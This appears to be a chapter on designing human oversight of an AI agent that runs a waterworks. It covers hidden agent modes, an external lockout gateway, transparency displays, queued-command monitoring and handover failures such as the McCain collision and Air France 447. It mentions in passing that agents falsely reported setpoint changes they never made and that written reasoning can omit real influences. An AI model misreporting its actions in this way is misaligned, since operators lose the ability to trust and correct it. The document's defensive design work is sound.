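The machine has four states, since each of its two modes can be paused or not. The caretaker's belief has two states, which makes eight possible pairs. Only four of these pairs can occur, and one is an error state. If the caretaker closes the outlet valve in that state, the works will start to fill up. When a queued command starts another pump, the caretaker will hear it start although nobody has pressed "Resume". This is blocking, which the caretaker experiences as an automation surprise.

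The table also shows why a simple trial might miss the fault. After the agent queues the job, the caretaker is still right about the pumps, and nothing looks wrong until somebody presses "Pause".

A search for errors that a newly arrived person could make has to start from every state the machine could already be in. If the agent queued a job an hour ago, for example, a single button press can cause an error. The display must show the current mode all the time, because someone who has just arrived won't have seen a message that flashed when the mode changed.

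Labeling the two modes is one fix, but the caretaker then has to read the label and remember that "Pause" works differently in each. Where stopping the pumps is safe, it is better to change the machine so that "Pause" always stops them and freezes the queue. The caretaker's simple belief is then correct, and repeating the search finds no error state.

Larger systems need a computer to do the search, since 20 independent on/off settings give more than a million combinations. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and, if it finds a violation, lists the steps that led there. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* applies model checking to this problem. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews this and related work.

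The result is only as accurate as the two models. If an analyst had assumed, as Raytheon did, that the Royal Majesty's autopilot checked for the invalid mark, the search would have missed the fault that put the ship aground. The model of the user is even less certain, because it is a guess about what someone will think, and only trials with real people can check it.

### The hidden modes of an AI agent

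An AI agent may behave differently while its screen shows the same mode label. In practice, its mode includes anything that changes how it will respond to the person's next action.

The agent's current goal is part of its mode. If the caretaker closes the outlet valve, an agent trying to protect water quality may leave it closed, while one trying to keep the town's tank full may open it again. The agent's permissions matter too, since an agent that can only recommend a dose is much less of a concern than one that can change it. The agent may also have delegated subtasks to other agents, and pausing it may not stop a helper that is washing a filter, just as "Pause" did not stop the queued commands in the example.

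An agent with three possible goals, four levels of permission, five subtasks that may each be running or not, and a queue that may or may not be empty can be in any of 3 × 4 × 2⁵ × 2 = 768 states. No caretaker could keep track of that many, although a model checker could search them easily.

A learned agent may not have a finite list of modes. Someone may have given it a goal in ordinary language, and its response to an event may depend on everything it has read since. An agent's own report of its mode is also unreliable, because Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. The pilots and officers in the earlier research used systems with fixed modes, so the findings apply to AI agents only by analogy. Still, an agent whose behavior depends on more hidden conditions, with no complete list of them, is unlikely to be easier to follow.

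Letting people talk to the agent in plain language may add to confusion about its mode. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, five of the six pilots who were still finishing their training entered a new target at least once without switching on the mode needed to reach it. They compare this to talking to a colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be acted on. A caretaker who types "Stop the pumps" and gets the reply "Stopping the pumps now" is even more likely to assume the pumps have stopped.

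### A few modes enforced from outside

If nobody can list the agent's internal modes, designers can instead limit what reaches the plant. A gateway, which is a simple program or a physical switch between the agent and the basic controllers, could enforce three modes:

| Mode | What can reach the plant | What the caretaker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in control | Commands from the agent, within fixed limits | "The agent is running the works and may change things." |
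| Agent locked out | Nothing from the agent, its helpers or its queue | "The agent cannot change anything. The controllers are holding the last approved settings." |
| Safe stop | Only a fixed sequence in the controllers | "The works is stopping. Do not restart any pumps." |

For this to work, every command has to pass through the gateway, including those from helper agents. The gateway must also hold the queue, so that locking the agent out freezes any scheduled commands. The mode on the screen should come from the gateway, and the agent should not be able to change it. The separate safety layer in Joo and Kim's tests is a partial precedent, although it judged commands one at a time.

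The gateway also makes the two-model search possible again, because the designer can assume that the agent might send any command at any moment instead of modelling its reasoning. If the search still finds no error state, the result holds however the agent behaves, provided that the gateway works as modelled and there is no other route to the pumps. The result shows only that the caretaker is right about who can change the plant. The agent may still run the plant badly while it is in control.

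The gateway will sometimes have to change mode without anyone commanding it, for instance when it loses contact with the agent. It should be able to reduce the agent's control automatically but never restore it, and when it does, it should sound an alarm until someone responds. The NTSB recommended this kind of continuous alarm after the Royal Majesty grounding.

### What the simpler design gives up

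Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, but they acknowledge that customers want many options and that different conditions call for different methods. Their results show that experienced pilots make good use of the choice. To join a course soon after takeoff, 13 of the 14 pilots used a quick mode on the control panel. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when they had more time, 11 of the 14 programmed the computer. A design with only one of these methods would have been easier to learn but worse for these pilots.

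If the caretaker locks the agent out while the river is muddy, the waterworks also loses the agent's adjustments to the coagulant dose, which stays where it is even if the river gets dirtier. An engineer might prefer to let the agent keep adjusting the dose while taking over everything else. The King Air pilots had the same all-or-nothing problem with Autoland. But if the gateway can lock the agent out of five pieces of equipment separately, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the caretaker again has to guess what the agent can still do.

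A reasonable compromise is to keep the separate controls on a second screen for the engineer and give the caretaker one button that locks the agent out of everything. The button must have the same result from all 32 combinations so that the caretaker has only one result to learn, and a model checker can confirm that it does.

Mauro and colleagues doubt that automation can become much simpler, because it has to deal with a complex environment. They want pilots to learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. That list is a sensible specification for the engineer's screen. Their doubt about simplifying automation is less of an objection to the gateway, because only the limits on the agent's commands have to be simple, and the agent itself can remain as complex as it needs to be.

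The proposal fails where the basic controllers cannot hold the plant steady without the agent. The caretaker could lock the agent out and see an accurate "Agent locked out" message while the plant drifted towards danger. In such a plant, the caretaker's screen should have a safe stop, if one exists, instead of a lockout button.

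## Showing what the agent will do next

The gateway shows the caretaker whether the agent can change anything at the waterworks. While it can, the caretaker also needs to know what the agent is about to do. If the agent plans to open the outlet valve at 03:05, a caretaker whose screen shows only the agent's mode and the current readings will not know this until the valve moves.

### Three levels of agent transparency

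Agent transparency is how far an interface shows an agent's goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The model that researchers have tested most often comes from a US Army laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an interface can show into three levels:

| Level | What the interface shows | Example at the waterworks |
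|---|---|---|
| 1: What the agent is doing | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Coagulant dose at maximum. Closing the outlet at 03:05." |
| 2: Why | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The water is getting cloudier and the dosing pump has no capacity left." |
| 3: What it expects | The predicted result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "The town's tank should last about six hours, or five if demand rises." |

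The levels of transparency follow the three parts of situation awareness (perception, understanding and foresight), each of which builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues argue that the levels of transparency do not have to build on each other. When time is short, a person may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, not the reasoning.

A person supervising an agent can go wrong by accepting a bad decision or by overriding a good one, so transparency should not always increase trust. If the display shows that the agent is unreliable, people should trust it less.

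### Where more information helped

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) systematically reviews 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system. About half involved military tasks, such as supervising drones. The clearest benefit came when people had to judge an agent's proposals. In several experiments, they accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones when the display showed more about the agent. Others found no difference in accuracy, but none found a decline. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased mental workload.

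A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps when the automation is right. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) cites an experiment in which transparency biased people towards agreeing with automated advice, so they used it less accurately.

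Twelve of the experiments in the review used students or other non-professionals. The reviewers consider this a weakness because the results may not apply to professionals. Here it is partly a strength, because the caretaker isn't a specialist either, but the participants had instructions, a defined task and no reason to be frightened.

### Where it had no effect or cost time

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test with 34 ship navigators. An automated system chose manoeuvres to avoid collisions and running aground, and the navigators had to work out what it was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

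The navigators had better situation awareness with the more transparent displays and reported no extra workload. Complex traffic made the task harder with every version, but greater transparency cancelled the effect of that complexity on situation awareness. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning, so the researchers advise care in using such displays where time is critical.

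The caretaker would probably need more effort than the navigators to follow the agent's reasoning, and would benefit less from it. According to the thesis behind the experiment, van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they needed to know, then refined the display with five. The reasoning on the screen therefore matched how navigators already thought about traffic at sea, whereas a caretaker has no established way of thinking about coagulation.

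The most discouraging result comes from a full nuclear power plant simulator, the setting most like the waterworks. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments there with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed what small automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, were doing, partly by putting this information beside the equipment concerned. Operators responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations and found the work less demanding.

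In the third experiment, the automation behaved more like an agent and carried out whole procedures, including a cold start of the plant. Two extra displays showed its current step, its past and coming actions, and any alerts. According to the 2022 review, operators with these displays had no better situation awareness and did no better at reaching their goals. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. The reviewers suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away.

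This is one experiment, but it is the closest in the review to an agent running a plant, and its displays listed upcoming actions. It suggests that the agent's next action should appear on the screen the caretaker is already reading and take up very little space.

### Movement that reveals its goal

A robot can show what it will do next by the way it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a movement legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal. They call it predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

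Predictability and legibility can conflict. When two bottles stand close together, the predictable way to grasp the right-hand one is to reach straight for it, but for the first half of the movement the hand could be heading for either. A legible reach swings out to the right first, which is less expected but makes the goal obvious sooner.

To plan such movements, the robot needs a model of the observer's guess. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal becomes more probable if the path so far would be a sensible way to reach it:

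P(G | path so far) = (1 ÷ Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

Here G is one of the possible goals, S is where the robot started and Q is where it is now. C is the cost of the path so far, for example its length. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S. P(G) is how probable the observer thought G was before the robot moved. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one, and exp means the number *e* raised to the power in brackets.

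Suppose a wheeled robot at the waterworks is 5 metres from each of two valves, which are 6 metres apart, and that each metre of travel has a cost of 1. The robot is going to the right-hand valve, and at first the caretaker thinks both are equally likely. If the robot drives straight towards its goal, after one metre it is 4.00 metres from the right-hand valve and 4.82 from the other. C, P(G) and V_G(S) are the same for both valves, so they cancel out:

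P(right) = exp(−4.00) ÷ (exp(−4.00) + exp(−4.82)) ≈ 0.69

If the robot instead spends its first metre moving directly sideways to the right, it is 4.47 metres from the right-hand valve and 5.66 from the other:

P(right) = exp(−4.47) ÷ (exp(−4.47) + exp(−5.66)) ≈ 0.77

The detour adds about half a metre to the trip and raises the caretaker's confidence from 69 to 77 percent. Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal along the path, giving more weight to the early part.

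An experiment tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot and a human reaching for one of two objects. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of movement was statistically significant but small.

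The weak point is the assumption about what people expect. Viewers found the robot's supposedly predictable reach no more predictable than its legible one. When the researchers asked five other people how they thought the robot would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One thought the robot's hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object.

There is also a limit to how much exaggerating the path helps. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility improved as the planner allowed the path to become less efficient, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. All these viewers could see the two possible goals. A firefighter who meets a robot in a smoky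 corridor doesn't know its possible goals, so even a clear swerve to the right may not show where it is going.

### Warning before the agent reaches its limit

An agent that predicts that it will fail can warn a person while there is still time to prepare. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built a competition around this ability. About 100 participants entered agents that ran a simulated electricity network by switching lines and adjusting power stations. A simulated opponent disconnected lines at random times, and a blackout ended the run.

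The agents could also send the operator an alarm that named one of three regions where they expected trouble. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and an agent with an empty budget could not send any. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three.

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, which would give an operator time to study the problem. Alarms less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count. If the network failed after a valid alarm, the agent received:

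alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead would score 60 with the right region and about 40 with the wrong one. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a run with no blackout scored 100. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of operating the network made up the rest.

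The two best agents each kept the network running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner warned of its other three blackouts too late, about 10 minutes beforehand. It planned up to four five-minute steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it could find no series of actions that would relieve an overloaded line. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads and sent more alarms. It had less than one unit of budget left 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

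Marot and colleagues also tested how hard it is to predict an agent's failures from outside. A simple alarm rule, based on lost and overloaded lines, gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with an agent that took sensible corrective action. A better rule that simulated the loss of further lines raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The capable agent could handle many of the problems that set off the alarm, so the rule used up its limited number of alarms on those and missed the less obvious problems that caused blackouts. If this holds more generally, improving an agent makes its remaining failures harder to foresee.

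The competition had no human operators and represented attention as a number in the software, so it did not test whether anyone would have understood the alarms or acted on them. An agent that avoided a blackout also received full marks however many false alarms it had sent. The 10-minute minimum suits a trained operator already at a desk, but in the earlier example of caretakers closing the outlet valve, one in a hundred needed more than 16 minutes.

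Language-model agents also need to recognise their limits. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 method in which a robot planner measures its uncertainty and asks a person for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. The method gives a statistical guarantee on how often the robot will complete its task. That guarantee depends on new situations resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and those in a plant in trouble may not. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* describes how agents doing software work commonly carry on when necessary information is missing, instead of noticing the gap and asking a person. A waterworks should therefore also have fixed triggers outside the agent, such as an alarm when the dosing pump reaches 80 percent of its maximum.

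### Whether to believe the stated plan

The easiest way to show what a language-model agent will do next is to have it write out its plan, as many agents already do. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified visible thoughts, plans and actions as one of six common design patterns. They say this can help people spot unsafe behaviour and step in, but only if the written reasoning reflects how the agent reaches its decisions.

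Research on language models only partly supports that assumption. Models can leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced the answer. But when a task is hard enough that a model has to work through it in writing, it is difficult for the model to hide what it is doing from someone who reads the text. Feng and colleagues cite 2025 papers on both points. The second finding provides little reassurance at the waterworks, because a model may well be able to choose a coagulant dose or open a valve without written reasoning.

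A plan can also mislead when the agent's reasoning is sound. The agent may revise the plan when the next reading arrives, have no information about a command from one of its helpers, or be unable to do what it describes. Anyone could check the false reports from Joo and Kim's agents against the controllers because those reports were about the past, but nobody can check a plan for the next ten minutes that way until the ten minutes are over.

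### Reading the queue instead

The alternative is to show the commands waiting to reach the plant. The gateway already holds the agent's queue, so it can send the list to the screen without involving the agent.

| | Agent's stated plan | Queued commands |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Text written by the agent | The gateway's own record |
| What it covers | Intentions, including steps the agent has not yet sent | Every command waiting to go to the plant, including those from helper agents |
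| What it can miss | Changes of mind and other agents' commands | Anything the agent has not queued yet |
| Reasons | Yes, though perhaps not the real ones | None |

Suppose the agent writes, "I will keep the outlet closed until the water clears." But at 01:30, before the trouble started, a helper agent had queued a command to open the outlet at 03:05 for a routine refill of the town's tank. The agent's statement is sincere, but the outlet will still open. A caretaker who reads only the plan won't expect this, because the command and its time appear only in the queue.

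Many agents decide on one step at a time and send each command immediately, so their queue of pending commands is nearly always empty. Someone looking at the empty list could conclude that nothing is about to happen, when the agent might open a valve in the next second.

The gateway could close this gap by holding every command from the agent in an on-screen queue for a fixed time, say two minutes, before passing it on. If the queue was empty at 02:50, the caretaker would know, without having to trust the agent, that it could not change anything before 02:52.

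The delay would slow the agent's response to a disturbance. This is probably acceptable at a waterworks, because K-water's models recalculate only every one to five minutes, and the basic controllers and safety instrumented system would still act immediately. A delay would be useless for a robot arm, which may need to change direction several times a second. Legible movement is a better solution for such machines.

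A caretaker won't understand a queued command like "P-204 START 02:55", so an engineer should write a plain sentence for each type of command in advance, such as "Pump 2 will start at 02:55". If a command depends on a condition, the sentence should include it, as in "Pump 2 will start if the tank falls below 2 metres". The list shows only the commands the control system will send. Equipment may fail to respond, as a valve did at Three Mile Island, so the screen has to confirm the result with a measurement.

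The agent's stated plan is still useful for checking the command queue. If the agent has to submit the plan in a fixed format, a simple program can compare the two and raise an alarm when they disagree. In the example, the program would find a command to open the outlet valve, which the plan listed as staying closed. The caretaker needs only the warning that the valve is due to open, while the engineer would want to see both the plan and the queue.

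### Reasons or deadlines

Designers could reasonably disagree about whether a newcomer needs the agent's reasons. Without them, a person can't tell a sensible action from a mistake, so they can't decide whether to stop it. The experiments on judging an agent's proposals support this view, as does the navigators' better understanding in complex traffic. A list of commands without reasons may also frighten someone into stopping an agent that is doing the right thing.

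The argument for leaving reasons out is that the first minute is too short to take them in. The navigators were experts, and they still needed longer when they saw the reasoning. In another experiment in the 2022 review, a robot told people what it saw and which way it was turning. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve their situation awareness, and the extra text seems to have made the task feel more demanding. The caretaker also cannot judge most technical reasons, and an explanation that nobody present can evaluate may simply persuade the caretaker to agree.

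For the first minute, the second argument is stronger, so the caretaker should see the next action and its deadline, for example "The outlet will open at 03:05. To prevent this, press Lock out agent." If the time is uncertain, the screen should show the earliest possible time, because a tired person given a range such as "between 03:05 and 03:20" may plan for the later end.

The only reasons that belong on the first screen are facts the caretaker can check. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes explanations that inform a person's decision from those that guide the person towards a choice already made. "The outlet will open at 03:05 because the meter shows clear water" informs a decision even for someone who knows nothing about water treatment. If the caretaker looks into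 the tank and sees brown water, the meter is probably wrong and the agent is about to send dirty water to the town. "Because predicted coagulant demand has returned to its normal range" explains the same decision but gives the caretaker nothing to check, so it should go on the engineer's screen.

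## Passing control without a gap

When the caretaker presses "Lock out agent", control of the waterworks has to pass to someone or something else. The agent and the caretaker can each do their part correctly and still leave a valve unattended, because each assumes the other is controlling it. Two well-documented accidents, on a warship and in an airliner, happened within a few minutes of a handover.

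### Six steps

A full handover has six steps. Two pilots can complete the first four in a couple of seconds by talking to each other, but a designer has to build each one into a plant.

| Step | At the waterworks | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An alarm sounds and the screen asks for a person | The agent carries on past its limits, or stops with nobody watching |
| Acknowledgement | The caretaker presses "I'm going to the outlet valve" | The agent may let go when nobody is coming |
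| Transfer | The gateway blocks the agent's commands and accepts the caretaker's | Both can move the same valve, or neither can |
| Confirmation | The screen shows who has control, and a meter shows the valve responding | The caretaker may have control without knowing it |
| Continued support | The controllers hold everything else, and an engineer is on the phone | The caretaker suddenly has to run the whole works |
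| Return of control | An engineer deliberately gives control back to the agent | The agent resumes by itself and undoes what the person did |

If the agent gives up control before a person has accepted it, no one is in control. The agent should therefore keep running the system until a person accepts. If the agent itself has failed, the basic controllers can hold the last approved settings until a person gives a command.

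The acknowledgement has to be separate from the button that silences the alarm, since a person may silence a siren just to be able to think. If nobody acknowledges the request in time, the gateway should call the duty engineer and, where the plant has a safe stop, start it before the process safety time runs out.

The transfer also has to deal with the agent's unfinished action. Feng and colleagues distinguish interruption, in which the user pauses or stops an agent, from takeover, in which the user controls the task directly. Neither term specifies whether the agent should abort its current action, finish the step or undo it. The software agents in their examples can often undo a step, but a waterworks can't retrieve water that has already reached the town, so the owner has to decide in advance what should happen for each type of job. For example, the gateway can cancel a pump start at once,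 but it may be better to let a filter wash run to its next safe point.

### The ship that seemed to lose its steering

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* give a timeline to the second. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed, and was holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to counter the current. At about 05:19 the commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed from the lee helm, the next position on the same console.

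At 05:20:39 control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. No supervisor had ordered this or knew about it. The rudder went to the centre, the ship began to drift left, and the helmsman, whose wheel no longer did anything, reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but the person at the lee helm, one seat away, did not know they had control of it.

The transfer of speed control also went wrong. The ship's two propeller shafts have separate throttles that normally move together, and the transfer uncoupled the throttles. When the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept driving the ship further into its left turn for more than a minute.

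Meanwhile, sailors had gone to an emergency steering position in the stern. When they took control, the setting there was 33 degrees left. The Navy faults the sailor for not checking the setting first, while the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official Singaporean investigation, traces the setting to a steering test the crew had just done there. Steering changed hands five times in all. The destroyer crossed in front of the tanker and the two collided at 05:23:58, 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the first transfer. Ten sailors died and 48 were hurt.

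The ship was in backup manual mode, which the commanding officer had ordered about 45 minutes earlier. According to the Singaporean investigators, this mode let any station take control of the steering without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concludes that this mode removed a safeguard, and recommends that such ships use their computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

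A station must still be able to take control without the other station's consent in case the other one breaks, just as the caretaker must be able to lock out an agent that does not respond. But taking control silently is dangerous. The station that loses control should sound an alarm and show where control has gone, in letters too large to miss.

The NTSB found that pressing an emergency override button on the console would have restored the steering and probably avoided the collision. But the crew first had to suspect that another station had control of the steering, and the Singaporean investigators found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had really failed. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a near miss in which a chief engineer spotted a similar error and returned the steering to the bridge within about a minute.

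The NTSB mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Several of the sailors had come from a ship with different steering controls. These training gaps are a reason to take the case more seriously for the waterworks, where the caretaker will have had no training on any version of the controls.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, followed by the system that controls engine power. One of the two copilots said "I have the controls", and the other acknowledged it.

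The exchange between the two people was almost perfect. Within seconds, an alarm sounded, one of them clearly stated who was flying, and the other replied. Yet in less than a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.

The crew did not know why they had been given control. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed but did not show the pilots this. The screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and a change in how the flight controls worked. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which the BEA thinks could lead a crew to fear flying too fast and raise the nose. The pilot flying did raise the nose, but the investigators could not determine why. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

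A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle to the air, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

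By then it was no longer clear who was flying. At 02:11:37 the second copilot said "controls to the left" and took over, but the first copilot took control back almost immediately without saying so. Neither could easily see how the other was moving his control stick. About two minutes later, both were moving their sticks at the same time. The recordings end at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

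An earlier handover had left the copilots badly placed to handle the emergency. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the autopilot disconnected. He listened while one copilot briefed the other, but did not name his deputy in front of them both or leave instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead. Once the emergency began, leadership passed to the more experienced copilot without anyone saying so.

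A message reading "Speed readings disagree" might have helped, but it would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Both pilots noticed the speed problem themselves within about ten seconds, and neither called for the procedure that deals with it. Similarly, in the earlier incidents that the BEA studied, nearly all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. A message for someone who has just been surprised therefore needs to include an action as well as the cause. In this case, the action would have been to set the pitch and engine power specified in the procedure.

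### Switching without a jolt

At each transfer of control on the McCain, the rudders moved to whatever angle was set at the new console (The Diplomat, 2017). Process plants can have the same problem. Suppose the agent is holding a valve 70 percent open and the manual setting, unchanged since last week, is 40 percent. When the caretaker switches to manual, the valve starts closing to 40 percent. If each percentage point passes 3 cubic metres of water an hour, the flow drops from 210 to 120 cubic metres an hour. A sudden change like this can shake trapped dirt loose from a filter, which is especially bad when the river is muddy.

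Control engineers avoid the jolt with bumpless transfer. The inactive setting follows the active one until the moment of the switch:

while the agent has control: manual setting = live valve position

when the person takes control: valve position = manual setting

The manual setting is then already at 70 percent, so the valve stays still until the caretaker moves it. This is easy to do on a screen, but a physical lever needs a motor to move it along with the valve. Without one, the person has to match the lever to the valve before switching, and the 33-degree setting on the McCain shows the risk of relying on that. Two buttons marked "Open a little" and "Close a little" avoid the problem because they always move the valve from its current position.

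Switching from the agent to a basic controller is harder, because most such controllers keep a running total of past error. A common type calculates the valve position *u* like this:

*u* = *K* × *e* + *A*

Here *e* is the present error (the target minus the measurement), and *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. *A* is the accumulated error, which grows while the measurement stays below the target. It lets a working controller remove a small error that would otherwise persist. If the controller is switched on but not connected to the valve, *A* keeps growing, which engineers call windup.

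Suppose the controller's target is 220 cubic metres an hour and the agent is holding the flow at 210, so *e* is 10. Let *K* be 0.5, and let *A* start at 65 and grow by 0.1 × *e*, or 1 point, each minute. After half an hour, *A* has reached 95. If the controller takes over now, its output is 0.5 × 10 + 95 = 100 percent, and the valve opens fully to correct an error of less than 5 percent.

The remedy is to recalculate the accumulated error continuously while the controller is waiting:

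*A* = live valve position − *K* × *e* = 70 − 5 = 65

When control switches, the controller outputs 5 + 65 = 70 percent, which is the valve's current position. It then opens the valve gradually until the flow reaches its target.

Bumpless transfer can hide the agent's mistakes. If 70 percent was the wrong position, the valve stays there after the handover, with no jolt to draw anyone's attention. The engineer should therefore check inherited valve positions against the list of departures from normal. An emergency shutdown should ignore the tracking rule, since its purpose is to move the valve.

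### What the message should contain

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a handover should give the person the current state, the detected hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. The Air France crew received a good deal of information about the state of the aircraft's systems, but little or none about the hazard or what to do. The survey also recommends recording who had control, when it changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient actually took control.

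The best evidence that the structure of a handover matters comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested the I-PASS method among doctors training in paediatrics at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

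The researchers compared 10,740 admissions before and after the hospitals adopted the method. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain part of the change. But harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, practice and observation by senior doctors, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from the order of the items.

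The result only partly applies to the caretaker. Both doctors in an I-PASS handover know medicine, have practised the format and can ask each other questions, and most of their patients are not in crisis. The caretaker has none of these advantages and can't spend two and a half minutes listening. Two parts of the method still seem worth borrowing. Contingency planning, which is missing from the survey's list, covers what to do if the first action fails. Synthesis requires the receiver to repeat the plan, which reveals any misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it.

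For the night of the muddy river, the message could read:

> The water is getting dirty and the works cannot correct it. Close the outlet valve before 03:10 to protect the town's tank. Call the engineer once the valve is closed, or if it jams. Closing it leaves the town about six hours of water. The agent is locked out, and the controllers are running everything else. Leave filter 3 shut because its wash is unfinished.

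This message is 59 words long and covers all six items and a contingency. The screen should show the first two sentences at once and the rest as the caretaker needs them. The button marked "I'm going to the outlet valve" is a crude form of synthesis, but it is a better check than "OK" because someone who has misread the message may hesitate before pressing it.

### Handing over one decision

The message gives the caretaker control of one valve and leaves the rest of the plant to the controllers. This partial handover suits a person under stress, who then has one thing to do and one result to watch. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a similar division for robots. Automatic protection on the machine handles fast physical hazards, because people react too slowly, and people make the important decisions that allow time for thought.

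Dividing control has the drawback that everyone must then know who controls what. The order on the McCain was a partial handover, and it was reasonable because it would have left the helmsman with only the steering. The Singaporean investigators considered it normal to divide these tasks in busy waters. The handover failed because control of the steering moved along with control of the speed.

After the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the automation was still doing more than the pilot may have realised. The flight controls would have kept the aircraft nearly level without his help, and the BEA says he needed only moderate movements, mainly to keep the wings level. He did need to correct a roll, because the aircraft had rolled more than 8 degrees in two seconds before he touched the stick, but he used large movements and pulled the nose up at the same time. One of the BEA's hypotheses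 is that he had trouble with controls that now worked differently in roll and in pitch. A caretaker who believes they must now run the whole works could likewise start adjusting pumps that the controllers are holding steady. The caretaker's screen should therefore disable every control except the ones the message mentions.

Designers also have to decide whether the agent or simpler automation should run the rest of the plant. The agent can adjust to changes in the water, which fixed settings can't. But the handover may have begun because the agent is at fault, and the same fault may affect its other tasks. Suppose dirt on the turbidity meter makes it read too low. The agent will add too little coagulant, and it may also put off washing the filters and conclude that the outlet can safely open. If a person took over only the dosing pump, the agent would still be running the filters and the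 outlet on the same false reading.

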